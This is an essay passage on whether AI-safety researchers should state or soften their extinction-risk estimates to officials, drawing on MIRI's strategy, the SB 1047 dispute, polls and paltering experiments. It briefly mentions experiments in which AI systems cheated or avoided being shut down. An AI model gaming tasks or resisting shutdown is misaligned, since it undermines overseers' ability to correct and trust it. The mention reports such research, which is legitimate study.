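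Marketing is a poor explanation for what Coxon and Hubinger wrote. Coxon gave up his shares and told people that his former employer was gambling with their lives. He may have wanted attention, and his post got over 110 million views, but he had no stake in Anthropic's valuation. Hubinger said that his company had no plan for controlling what it was trying to build, which would be an unlikely marketing message weeks before a share sale. When the company replied, it talked about safeguards and didn't repeat his number. I find marketing a more plausible motive for polished statements in which a company describes a terrible danger and then presents itself as the responsible party. Anthropic's leaders may still believe every word of such statements, since a warning can be both sincere and good for business.

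AI companies have incentives both to overstate and to understate risk, so the official can't correct their numbers by always doubling or halving them. He can ask whether a number is the speaker's own estimate, and which models and what period it covers. He can also compare what the company tells different people. If Anthropic's lobbyist assures him that the latest model is low risk and says nothing more, he can point out that the prospectus warns investors of "existential risks to humanity" and ask why the lobbyist didn't mention them.

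## MIRI's blunt public warnings since 2023

An official who distrusts AI companies' statements about risk may prefer to ask people who don't sell AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, has warned of human extinction more bluntly than almost anyone, and its staff have explained why they refuse to soften the message. Since 2023 they have taken these blunt warnings to senators, journalists and the public.

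### From research to public warning

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. They wanted to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because they assumed a more intelligent machine would also be more moral. Yudkowsky then decided this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to making such machines safe. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (Bourgon, 2024) reports that Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, wrote in 2020 that the research push MIRI began in 2017 had "largely failed".

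In March 2023 Yudkowsky wrote an article for TIME titled "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down". He called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, enforced by an international agreement. The article was the most visited page on TIME's website for a week. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, was surprised by how reasonably the public and policymakers responded to such arguments.

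Later that year Bourgon attended a Senate forum on AI, which Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, opened by asking participants for their p(doom). In his written statement, Bourgon called human extinction "the most likely outcome" of developing smarter-than-human AI before solving alignment. He added that present-day systems posed no existential threat.

In January 2024 Bourgon announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. MIRI wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Failing that, it wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut projects down later. Bourgon thought these efforts were "very unlikely to save us", but more likely to than any other plan he knew of.

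His colleague Lisa Thiergart dissented in a footnote. She thought MIRI could achieve more with technical research that would convince government scientists, regulators and AI companies than with philosophical arguments for the public. A reader worried that if MIRI staked its reputation on alignment being hard, and researchers then made progress or merely seemed to, people might stop listening to its other warnings. Another replied that MIRI should say what it believed, and that people *should* trust it less if it turned out to be wrong. A softened estimate makes this accountability harder because nobody knows what the speaker really predicted.

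### The case for not softening the message

Gretta Duleba, MIRI's communications manager, wrote the communications strategy that MIRI (2024) published in May. Several people had advised her to be more diplomatic, stay inside the Overton window and build up credibility instead of losing it by sounding weird. Duleba replied that MIRI wanted to "shatter" the window, not shift it.

She gave three reasons. Many other groups were already taking the pragmatic approach, and many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but gave a "watered-down version" in public. Audiences were numb to ordinary political talk and knew when someone was manipulating them. Most importantly, only the full message could motivate measures as large as MIRI wanted.

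Duleba named none of the people who privately agreed with her, so outsiders can't check her accusation. If she was right about them, somebody ought to give the blunt warnings they don't, but that doesn't mean everybody should, since officials also need help with modest laws.

She also gave no evidence that audiences notice when a message is watered down. Soares suggests how they might in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, part of the online supplement to his book with Yudkowsky. He argues that people tend to argue badly from a worry they consider secondary, because their reasons for considering it secondary are also weaknesses in the argument. For example, a researcher who thinks ordinary policing could mostly handle AI-assisted terrorism will struggle to explain why it calls for a worldwide halt. This seems plausible for that researcher, but much less so for a specialist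 who is deeply worried about terrorism.

The argument from the size of the measures depends on what a speaker wants, and MIRI wants far-reaching measures. In November 2025 its governance team published a draft treaty, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues' *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty would limit the scale of AI training and restrict some research, while leaving people free to use current, safe applications. An official who puts the risk at 2% might vote for compulsory safety tests but would probably balk at this treaty.

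This is in some tension with the argument on the book's website that even a 5% chance of killing everyone would justify shutting down the field. If officials reasoned that way, "at least 5%" would be enough. Duleba evidently thought they don't, since she wrote that they would pass strong enough laws only once they understood that these systems would kill everyone, "including their children". Her argument gives a campaigner who wants only safety tests little reason to be blunt, though the campaigner may have other reasons.

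Duleba accepted that people might leave MIRI "discounted or uninvited in the short term", and hoped that its reputation for straight talk would survive. MIRI has still received many invitations. The book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, came out in September 2025 and became a bestseller. 4o4 AI's *MIRI Newsletter 125* reports that Yudkowsky and Soares briefed Senator Bernie Sanders, and that MIRI's communications team has grown from five people to thirteen. According to MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), MIRI published an article in The Hill calling on the American government to lead a global halt, and Soares spoke at a meeting of chief executives. Soares also took part in a debate hosted by the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, who ended it by backing a treaty to ban superintelligence. However, nobody can count the invitations MIRI didn't receive, and Sanders was already sympathetic.

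### Evidence from a dinner and the book's endorsements

In mid-2025, while promoting the book, Soares urged people to say what they believe about AI "loudly and often", especially if they work in policy (Soares, 2025, *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*). By courage he meant naming the real problem plainly. He thought a speaker could still be polite, tell a senator that he needn't agree, and work with him on other things in the meantime.

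Soares's test is whether the speaker has conveyed the core of the situation and how dire she thinks it is. She passes if she says, "On my model, this is your most likely cause of death." She fails if she says, "We can all agree that it'd be bad if AIs helped terrorists" when she is mainly worried about superintelligence, or "even if the chance is very small, it's worth attention" when she thinks the chance is large.

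His best-known evidence is a dinner with an elected official in late 2024. He had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, but their boldest warning was that future AIs might help Iranians make nuclear material. The official replied that they had a much bigger fear, which was that AI would improve itself, become superintelligent and wipe out humanity, and that this could start within three years.

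The guests misjudged the official, and their caution wasted time with a potential ally. But nobody changed the official's mind by being blunt, because the official already agreed. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wrote in the comments that he thought the anecdote showed which beliefs go over well, not how people should express them. A politician who has dinner with people worried about AI is also likely to be more interested in it than most, so we can learn little from the story about an official who starts at 2%.

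The reactions to advance copies of the book are better evidence, and Soares was unusually open about how he had collected them.

| People approached | What happened |
|---|---|
| Celebrities contacted without an introduction | Few replied |
| Media personalities who don't endorse books | Many offered an interview instead |
| People who work in AI | Most declined to comment |
| Elected officials | Most declined to comment, though some gave private praise |
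| Seven national security professionals | Five gave strong praise, one gave qualified praise, one had no time |
| People with a slight personal connection to the authors | Most gave a solid endorsement |

The response from security professionals impressed Soares most. He thought he had approached only seven, so the five who gave strong praise were most of those he asked. But he didn't explain how he chose the seven, and he focused on this group after seeing that it had responded well. The sample is also so small that, even if he had drawn it at random, a standard 95% confidence interval for the share who would give strong praise would run from about 29% to 96%.

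People can praise the book without agreeing with it. The online supplement prints statements from six security figures, apparently all those who responded. Jon Wolfsthal, a former adviser to the president, thought it made a compelling case that superhuman AI would "almost certainly" annihilate humanity. Suzanne Spaulding, formerly of the Department of Homeland Security, said only that the authors raise an "incredibly serious issue". R.P. Eddy, formerly of the National Security Council, wanted guardrails but would "keep betting on humanity". Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's AI centre, was sceptical that AI's current path would lead to extinction. But he thought this might be a failure of his imagination, and that the authors' proposals deserved serious consideration.

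All six had left the government posts that gave their endorsements weight, so they risked less than a serving politician would. No member of Congress who had praised the book privately was yet willing to do so in public. The endorsements show that a very blunt book didn't repel experienced security officials, though many people in Washington would have predicted that it would. Nobody sent the same people a milder book, so it's unknown whether one would have done worse.

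### The dispute over SB 1047

California legislators weakened SB 1047, an AI safety bill, before passing it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Soares says the final version more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters, some of whom were his friends, to be much more explicit about extinction and to ask for regulation with real force. After the veto, one of them told him the advice had been completely wrong, because the bill was already slightly too controversial.

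Soares thought the mild framing had hidden the danger. Senator Ted Cruz warned that regulation would set America behind China, and J.D. Vance said it would entrench the big technology companies. Soares took this to mean that politicians saw an attempt to regulate a normal young industry. He asked why the bill's supporters were requesting annual reports if they really believed everyone might die. He thought people could tell that something was "fishy". But he admitted that he and his friend had each read the same events as support for what they already believed.

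Shlegeris argued that a more restrictive bill would have been easier to attack, and that fewer people would have seen it as a step in the right direction. He couldn't think of anyone who would have switched from opposing the bill to supporting it because it was stronger, and surely not the AI companies and investors who lobbied against it and, in his view, probably persuaded Newsom to veto it. He also thought the actual bill would have reduced the risk of an AI takeover, though it fell well short of what was needed.

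Soares replied that he had wanted a bill designed around the threat of extinction, which scientists and industry leaders had already described in public, rather than the same bill with a few more restrictions. He recalled saying at the time that this would make the bill less likely to pass but better for the public conversation, though he allowed that hindsight might have affected his memory.

They could therefore agree about the odds but disagree about the advice. Suppose the mild bill had a 40% chance of becoming law and would have cut the risk by 1 percentage point, while an explicit one had a 10% chance and would have cut it by 5 points. The expected reduction is 0.4 points for the mild bill and 0.5 for the explicit one. Slightly different invented numbers would favour the mild bill. The calculation also leaves out the effect on public debate. Soares thought people had learned from the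 real bill that annual reports could more or less solve the problem, and that nobody could mention extinction and be taken seriously.

Shlegeris attributed the recent change of mood in Washington almost entirely to improvements in AI. Soares gave more credit to people who had spoken bluntly to Congress, and to experiments in which AI systems cheated or avoided being shut down. He pointed out that congressional staff had received him well in the summer of 2023, and that the dinner took place before two advances that made a strong impression, OpenAI's o3 and a new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

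These dates don't settle the question, because GPT-4 had come out in March 2023. Bourgon listed its abilities and the reaction to ChatGPT among the reasons for MIRI's change of strategy. The blunt campaign and the rapid improvement in AI happened over the same period, so it is very hard to tell how much each changed people's minds.

### A speaker who puts the risk at 25%

Soares thought that disputes between people who put the risk at 25% and people who put it above 90% made them sound hesitant in front of officials. He suggested they could set the dispute aside and speak confidently about their shared belief that companies were recklessly trying to build superintelligence without knowing what they were doing.

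A commenter who identified with "the 25% perspective" said he couldn't honestly broadcast "this is ridiculous and should stop". He thought a coalition to stop AI could make many possible futures much worse, so he would have to specify what he wanted the coalition to do. He compared this to Iranian leftists who confidently said the Shah's regime was ridiculous and should end. He thought they were right in a sense, but he didn't think their slogan had been a good one, because so much depended on *how* the regime ended.

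One commenter replied that many people in AI safety do wish development would stop, but are so afraid of encouraging a harmful kind of stop that they end up telling outsiders stopping is naive. He admitted he had sometimes made this mistake and was now trying to say more consistently that he wished people "just wouldn't do this". He still objected to calling the situation unacceptable by "normal standards of risk management", arguing that no normal standards exist for the future of humanity.

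His position shows that someone can state the risk plainly without demanding a ban. He could tell an official, "I think there's about a 25% chance of catastrophe. I wish nobody were building this, but some ways of stopping it could make things worse." That would be as candid as anything MIRI says. If he called for a stop because it sounded braver, he would be misrepresenting his view of the policy.

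Soares's own advice can also leave an official without a numerical estimate, since someone who puts the risk at 5% and someone who puts it at 95% could both sincerely call the race to superintelligence "reckless". The word conveys more alarm than "a serious risk" but is just as imprecise.

Bold speakers can also exaggerate how much others agree with them. In the same discussion, Soares said that almost nobody who had studied the issues thought the chance of danger was "really small". Other commenters objected, and one mentioned a well-known critic whose p(doom) he recalled as about 1%. A quarter of the researchers in the December 2024 survey gave 1% or less. An official should hear that such researchers exist, though Soares could reply that many of them hadn't studied the arguments closely.

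### What the book's title claims

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* sounds like a statement of certainty. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), the introduction to a podcast with Soares, calls the book "unequivocal" and says its thesis is that humanity's present path will "almost certainly" end in extinction.

MIRI often words the claim more cautiously. In May 2026 MIRI (2026) wrote that if anyone builds superhuman AI "using present methods, the most likely outcome is catastrophe". Unlike the title, this covers only present methods and calls the outcome likely rather than certain. On its page about itself, MIRI calls extinction both the "default outcome" and, a few lines later, a "live possibility". Someone who read only "live possibility" might easily think that MIRI put the risk at 5%.

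Soares says he doesn't mean the book title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as a certainty. In Exame's *Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes* (2026), a Brazilian interview, he asks people to read it like "if our bus goes off that cliff, we'll die". The bus might catch on a tree, he says, but it makes sense to stop it before arguing about the exact odds. He also stresses that the title begins with "if", because nobody has to build superintelligence.

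That "if" matters when comparing the title with his p(doom). IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity* (2026) reports that he puts the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 50%. If extinction would come only from superintelligence built in that time, then:

chance of extinction = chance that someone builds it × chance that everyone dies if they do

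A person who gives 60% to the first and 95% to the second gets 57%, while a person who gives 90% and 60% gets 54%. Both could say "above 50%", but the title fairly summarizes the first person's view and considerably exaggerates the second person's. Yudkowsky's overall estimate, above 95%, is close to the title on any reading.

People are used to discounting short slogans. Nobody reads "Smoking kills" on a cigarette packet and concludes that every smoker dies of it. But smokers can check the slogan against statistics and deaths in their own families, whereas an official who reads the title of a book about superintelligence has only the authors' word to go on.

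Some of the book's allies don't accept the claim. One commenter who strongly agreed with Soares's advice to speak without shame said he didn't believe that everyone would die. He suggested that people could defend, with equal confidence, the position that the threat is real and society should do more about it. Another commenter had preordered the book but thought its title was false. If a researcher with a credence of 30% hands the book to an official without comment, the official may reasonably assume she agrees with the title. She would then be shading her estimate upwards with other people's words, just as "Surveys say about 10%" would shade it downwards. She can avoid this by saying, "They're much more certain than I am, but I think the danger is real, and I'd put it at 30%."

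### Whether the bluntness is chosen for effect

Duleba wrote that MIRI was "simply telling the truth as we know it". She also wrote that MIRI had considered every option and spoke bluntly because that had the best chance of success. A sceptic could reply that bluntness is then just another technique, and that MIRI would drop it if something milder worked better.

MIRI studies its audience. In *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap*, Howe describes staff who disagreed about how people respond, took advice from Washington insiders and experimented with rapid message testing. Politicians' advisers use similar methods, but a speaker can test which explanation people understand without changing what she claims to believe. Howe says his team had many false starts in trying to make its writing approachable while keeping its "no-nonsense honesty". The team could have avoided this difficulty if it had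 been willing to be less honest.

MIRI also has a financial interest in raising alarm. *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025) set a target of $6 million, and donors would presumably give less to an organisation that thought the danger had passed. Soares's private conduct suggests he isn't exaggerating to please them. He says he hasn't paid into his retirement account for ten years, which would be a costly choice if he were only pretending to be worried.

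Soares's advice about manner is easier to criticise. He wanted people to talk about the threat as if it were obvious, because listeners notice when a speaker seems ashamed of a belief. Shlegeris agreed about the shame, but thought it a mistake to treat a belief as obvious when the listener doesn't share it. The listener may wonder whether the speaker takes them for an idiot, and may feel unable to ask for the speaker's reasons. Soares then explained that he didn't want anyone to *pretend* to find something obvious. A researcher who is unsure should therefore sound unsure, even if confidence would be more persuasive.

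Since 2026 MIRI has also adjusted its emphasis somewhat to suit its audience. Its news service, AI StopWatch, covers jobs, robots, privacy and low-quality AI content as well as extinction. MIRI hopes that honest commentary on the other subjects will make readers who have never thought about extinction more willing to consider its views on it. It explains this openly, so a reader who comes for news about jobs can easily find out what MIRI fears most.

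A campaigner at PauseAI, which wants to halt development of the most powerful AI, had less success with other issues. In a comment on Soares's post, the campaigner described about a year of soul-searching over the strategy, and said they had at first expected people who joined for any reason to eventually take the danger of extinction seriously. The group got the organisers of a Facebook community of 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI to share its material, but nobody took it up. Its copyright campaigns also attracted little attention. The commenter concluded that extinction should be "front-and-centre" in everything PauseAI did. When the group later protested against Google DeepMind for breaking its safety commitments, the signs and speeches all gave extinction as a major reason to care.

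## How audiences respond to blunt, softened and later exposed statements

Most of the evidence for and against MIRI's bluntness comes from people's recollections of dinners, bills and campaigns, which don't show how audiences would have responded to a different message. Experiments can test this by randomly giving similar people different statements. Researchers have run such experiments on parts of the problem, but mostly with members of the public and often on subjects far from AI.

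A researcher who softens her estimate expects the official to take a milder statement more seriously. She also expects that he won't find out she was holding back, or won't mind much if he does.

### Whether the public finds extinction absurd

Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked 1,770 American adults in late October how likely it was that AI would destroy humanity at some point in the future. About 20% said very likely and 34% said somewhat likely (53% combined, because of rounding). Only 14% said it was not likely at all, a share that should have been much larger if most people thought the idea was ridiculous.

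The 53% is a poor measure of firm belief, though. Unlike most of the poll's other questions about AI, this one had no "not sure" option, so people who had never thought about it had to choose a side. Answers to other questions in the same list were also hard to reconcile. 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63% thought it likely that AI would become so intellectually advanced that humans couldn't control it. Those figures add up to 124%, so at least 24% of people must have called both predictions likely. Someone could believe both, but I suspect that many respondents were reacting to how plausible each sentence sounded by itself.

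The wording of a question also affects how much concern people report. When YouGov asked 1,110 adults in late 2024 about the possibility of AI ending the human race, 36% said they were very or somewhat concerned, according to MarketingProfs. In another poll, YouGov first asked about the end of humanity without mentioning a cause, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. Concern was higher for several specific causes, including AI. This is illogical, since anyone worried that AI will end humanity should also worry that humanity will end. YouGov's explanation is that naming a cause makes people more likely to say they are concerned.

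Surveys that ask less dramatic questions also find a lot of worry. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025, and 48.6% called AI very or extremely risky for society. Quinnipiac University (2026) found more concern than excitement about AI.

These polls suggest that a researcher who mentions extinction on television won't sound like a crank to most viewers. They don't show whether "30%" would sound more or less credible than "10%", because none of them tested reactions to a speaker. They do suggest that softening her estimate could backfire, because a viewer who already thinks AI will probably destroy humanity may find an expert's "about 10%" reassuring.

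The polls are harder to apply to legislators, who know more than most voters about what their colleagues will support and can lose their seats for looking foolish. But legislators also follow opinion polls, and one who believes that voters find the risk of extinction absurd may be willing to discuss it after learning that many don't.

### Experiments with AI risk messages

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran the most relevant randomised tests, in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its present harms or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. Participants were still much more worried about present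 harms than about catastrophe.

Hoes and Gilardi's findings weaken one argument for choosing a milder topic, which is that talking about extinction will distract people from problems such as bias and misinformation. A researcher can apparently raise both. But reading a headline is very different from questioning an expert in person, and the study tested what people worried about rather than whom they trusted.

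*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) is a small study of people who heard the blunt message in person, at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised objections he had collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded.

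The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people didn't change their answer, but 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. The effect depended heavily on how much people already knew.

| How much they had heard about the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
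| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Most legislators are presumably more like the first group than the last, which is encouraging for a blunt speaker. The expert figures come from only ten people, two of whom changed their minds.

Soares studied the effect of his own talk and had no comparison group that heard a milder speaker or none at all. Some people may have raised their estimates because that seemed to be the expected answer after an hour in the room, although the survey was anonymous. Most importantly, the audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and their average estimate was above 50% before he spoke, so the results are little evidence of how a sceptic would react.

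We can still use the result to check the claim that bluntness destroys a speaker's credibility. If the audience took Soares to mean 95%, and each person averaged their own estimate with his, the rise from 50.5% to 56.9% implies they gave his a weight of about 14%. Among people who had heard only a little about the subject, a rise of 12 points from a similar starting point implies a weight of about 27%. So the audience discounted his estimate heavily but didn't ignore it. If he had softened it to 10% and received the same weight, the average would have fallen to about 45%, or lower if people had trusted the milder figure more.

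Agreement with even a mild message varies widely by audience. Kestin and Soares asked their audience whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, and 93% already did before the talk. They compare this with 70% of 1,001 American voters in a July 2023 poll and about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Many congressional staff are recent graduates, so the Harvard figure may be a better guide to their views than the voter figure, but neither group was a sample of congressional staff.

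### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Some researchers don't state their risk estimate because they would have to add that it is very uncertain, and they expect this to make them look ignorant. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested a similar fear in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). Their five experiments, one of which ran on the BBC News website, involved 5,780 people and used facts about subjects such as immigration and global warming. Some participants saw only a figure, while others also saw a numerical range or a verbal warning that the figure was uncertain.

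People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words rather than numbers. This suggests that if the researcher said "30%, though I could easily defend anything from 10% to 60%", she would lose less trust than she fears, and probably less than if she said vaguely that nobody really knows.

The comparison with official statistics isn't perfect. Their uncertainty comes from errors in surveys and measurements, and statisticians can usually calculate a fairly narrow range. The researcher's range is much wider and comes from her own judgement. An official who accepts a margin of error on the unemployment rate might still conclude from a range of 10% to 60% that she doesn't know anything. He would at least be reacting to her real state of knowledge, which she could then discuss with him.

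### Silence, kind lies and the person who hears them

Most research on the second prediction, that listeners won't mind, is about lies meant to help the listener. It is more relevant to softening than research on fraud is, because a researcher who understates the risk usually thinks she is helping.

*The surprising costs of silence* (2018) reports seven experiments with 3,883 participants on how speakers and listeners judge well-meant deception. Speakers focused on how deceiving would hurt them, such as through guilt about breaking a moral rule, and often thought leaving something out was more ethical than telling a kind lie. Listeners cared more about whether the deception helped or harmed them, and often thought the kind lie was more ethical.

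This is awkward for the honesty codes discussed earlier, which all treat refusing to answer as better than stating a false figure. A researcher may feel virtuous for saying "I'd rather not give a number" while the official feels that she put her conscience ahead of his needs. But the result is not a reason to say "10%", because listeners forgave lies that benefited them, and a false estimate seldom helps an official who has to decide how to vote. He is more likely to consider both the refusal and the lie harmful, unless she explains why she is refusing.

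People who aren't involved tend to judge misleading silence less harshly than false statements. Medical Xpress' *Children, as well as adults, are more lenient towards 'lies of omission'* (2021) describes research by Hajimu Hayashi of Kobe University and his colleagues that found this in both adults and children. A researcher who asks colleagues whether it was all right to withhold her estimate from an official may therefore get more reassurance than the official would give her.

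People also want different things for themselves than they approve of for others. Katarzyna Cantarero and Michał Białek gave nearly 900 Americans stories about people evaluating two cooks' failed dishes, where one cook took criticism well and the other struggled with it. Participants rated evaluators who lied to spare the cooks' feelings as more moral than those who told the blunt truth, according to Science in Poland. But Nautilus reports that 70% chose an honest evaluator for themselves.

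An official choosing an expert adviser is much like a participant choosing an evaluator for himself. The official probably has stronger reasons to want honesty, since he needs accurate advice to make a decision and no one's feelings need sparing. But 30% of participants didn't choose an honest evaluator even for a dish, and some officials may prefer an adviser who doesn't alarm them.

Jensen, Levine and colleagues, in *Lying is ethical, but honesty is the best policy*, studied what people think of speakers who check how a listener would react to the truth before deciding whether to tell it. Participants trusted these speakers less, and considered them less ethical, than speakers who were honest without checking. The difference shrank when participants could be certain that checking wouldn't lead to a harmful lie. An official probably has little reason, then, to object if a researcher preparing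 to meet him asks his staff how much he knows about AI so that she can explain it properly. He has more reason to object if she asks whether he could cope with her estimate of 30% and is ready to say "10%" if the answer is no.

### Paltering in negotiations

Misleading people with true statements, such as the researcher's "at least 5%", is also called "paltering". In *Artful Paltering* (2017), Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues tested how it works in negotiations and what happens when the other side finds out.

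In their face-to-face experiment, 80 students each tried to sell an imaginary property to a buyer who was secretly working for the experimenters. The land was worth much more for shops and offices than for housing, and the students asked whether the buyer planned to use it commercially. The buyer did, and depending on the condition, admitted this, lied that the land was for housing, or replied with something true, such as "We have only ever developed residential property before." After the negotiation, the students learned what the buyer had really planned.

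| | Buyer told the truth | Buyer paltered | Buyer lied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest price the seller would accept, on average | $53.6 million | $46.5 million | $45.2 million |
| Sellers who believed the buyer planned commercial use | 92% | 8% | 3% |
| Buyer's honesty after the reveal, from 1 to 7 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Change in willingness to negotiate with the buyer again | −0.3 | −2.1 | −2.1 |

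Paltering misled people almost as effectively as lying. Before the reveal, the students trusted truthful, paltering and lying buyers about equally. Afterwards, trust fell by 1.85 points on a seven-point scale if the buyer had paltered and by 2.24 if the buyer had lied. The differences between truthful and paltering buyers were very large by the standards of psychology, at about 1.4 standard deviations for the price and 1.6 for honesty.

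Rogers and colleagues conclude that people judge an exposed palter about as severely as an exposed lie. That is slightly too strong, because a study with fewer than 30 people in each group can't show that two effects are equal. When they repeated the test online with 155 people, the palterer again did a little better. Compared with telling the truth, paltering lowered trust in the buyer by 1.00 point and lying lowered it by 1.36. Taking both experiments at face value, paltering did roughly three-quarters to four-fifths as much damage as lying. Saying "at least 5%" instead of "about 10%" therefore gives a researcher very little protection if the official learns her real estimate.

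She is also likely to underestimate how much he would mind. In another of their experiments, 98 pairs of people negotiated by online chat. Buyers told to palter rated their own honesty at 5.0 out of 7 on average, while the sellers, once they knew the facts, rated it at 2.8. Pairs with such a buyer failed to reach a deal 15% of the time, compared with 2% for the other pairs.

People judge their own paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements, as less ethical when it answers a direct question. Rogers and colleagues asked 255 people to imagine selling a car with engine trouble and telling the buyer that it drove smoothly and had started in freezing weather. Participants rated their own ethics at 2.74 out of 7 when they imagined that the buyer had asked about the engine, and at 3.41 when the buyer hadn't asked. The paper's abstract attributes this judgement to the people who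 were misled, but the participants were rating their own behaviour. The result still suggests that a researcher who misleads an official in answer to a sincere question may know she is doing something worse than staying vague in a speech.

Francesca Gino, who co-wrote the paper, later faced accusations of falsifying data in other work, which she denies. In Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a page on who collected the paper's data, three of her four co-authors say she was involved in collecting data only for a preliminary survey of 184 executives, and the fourth says he doesn't know. None of the results described here comes from that survey.

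An official who learns that a researcher understated AI risk could be more forgiving than the students in the land negotiation, or less. The buyer gained money at the seller's expense, so the official may forgive a researcher who only wanted to keep the conversation going. Officials also meet lobbyists every week and may expect them to shade the truth. But the students lost only a few dollars in bonus payments and had no reason to see the buyer again. The official may have repeated the researcher's estimate in a speech or relied on it in a vote, and he would have to explain himself to colleagues if it turned out to be false.

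The cost also depends on the chance that he finds out. In the earlier example, an official starting at 2% ends up at 6% if he hears "10%" and trusts it, but only at 4.8% if "30%" makes the researcher sound like a crank. Suppose he goes back to 2% if he discovers that she softened her figure. If the chance of discovery is *e*, then:

expected final estimate = (1 − *e*) × 6% + *e* × 2%

This falls to 4.8% when *e* is 30%. So even if she loses most of her credibility by being blunt, softening no longer helps her once the chance that he will find out is above about 30%. The chance could easily be higher than that if she has given her real estimate on a podcast, or to colleagues who talk to his staff. The calculation ignores any damage to other researchers' reputations, which would lower the threshold.

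### Fauci's herd-immunity estimates

In December 2020, Anthony Fauci, then the most prominent American government scientist working on COVID-19, told Donald McNeil of the New York Times that he had based his public estimates of the herd immunity threshold partly on what the public was ready to hear. The threshold is the share of the population that must be immune before a disease stops spreading.

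Fauci had raised his figure over the preceding weeks, from 70 to 75% to as much as 85%. He said he had used the lower range when polls suggested that only about half of Americans would take a vaccine. When newer polls showed 60% or more would, he thought, "I can nudge this up a bit." He also said nobody knew the real number and he believed it was between 70% and 90%, but he wasn't going to say 90% because it might discourage people.

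There were scientific reasons for raising the estimate too. In the simplest model, if each infected person would infect *R* others when nobody is immune, the threshold is:

threshold = 1 − 1/*R*

An *R* of 4 gives 75%, and an *R* of 10 gives 90%. An honest estimate would have gone up as evidence accumulated that the virus spread more easily than scientists had first thought. McNeil reported that Fauci was responding partly to new science and partly to his sense that the country was ready to hear what he really thought. A listener who heard only the changing figures couldn't have separated these reasons.

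His "70 to 75%" resembles the researcher's "at least 5%". It wasn't clearly false, because it lay within the range he considered possible, but he had chosen the reassuring end of that range with the polls in mind. Like the researcher, he seems to have meant well. He was also unusually open about his choice, volunteering the explanation to a newspaper during the pandemic. A few days later he told CNN that the figures were only estimates and that people needed to be humble about what they didn't know.

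At least one legislator, Senator Marco Rubio, publicly accused Fauci of distorting the level of vaccination needed. Rubio said that many people in "elite bubbles" thought the public had to be tricked into doing the right thing, and he linked this to Fauci's earlier advice against wearing masks, which he called a lie. His response shows how an expert's admission about one number can help critics attack the expert's other statements.

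The admission's effect on public trust is much harder to determine. Republicans already trusted Fauci far less than Democrats did before the interview, and in the following years people argued about his views on masks, school closures and the origin of the virus. Any of these could have caused a fall in his ratings after December 2020. Rubio, a Republican, may have criticised him whatever he had said. The case is good evidence that experts do shade figures for their audiences and that opponents will use this against them, but weak evidence about how the average listener responds.

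Fauci's estimate was also easier to check than an estimate of extinction risk. Other epidemiologists could calculate the threshold from data on how the virus spread, and some did. An official who suspects that a researcher has understated her 10% estimate can only ask her or her colleagues what she really thinks. She is therefore less likely to be caught, but if she is, he has no independent way to decide which of her other statements to keep believing.

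### The comparison that is missing

Nobody appears to have published an experiment comparing how legislators respond to blunt and softened estimates of extinction risk from comparable experts, or testing how they respond when they later learn that an estimate was softened. ControlAI's briefings and Soares's dinner with an elected official come closest, but neither had a comparison group.

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports surveys of local officials conducted in 2022 and 2023. In a similar survey, an experimenter could randomly assign officials different statements to read, then ask how likely they think extinction is, how much they trust the speaker and whether they would meet her. A second survey some weeks later could tell half of them the speaker's actual estimate and repeat the questions.

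Finding enough legislators would be difficult. With 70 in each group, an experimenter could reliably detect only a fairly large difference in trust, about half a standard deviation or more. If a third signed a statement after the blunt briefing, about half would have to sign after the mild one for the difference to stand out clearly from chance. Detecting a difference in trust of a fifth of a standard deviation would take nearly 400 people in each group, more than half the members of the House of Commons. Legislators' staff are more numerous and often decide who gets a meeting, so they would be a sensible substitute.

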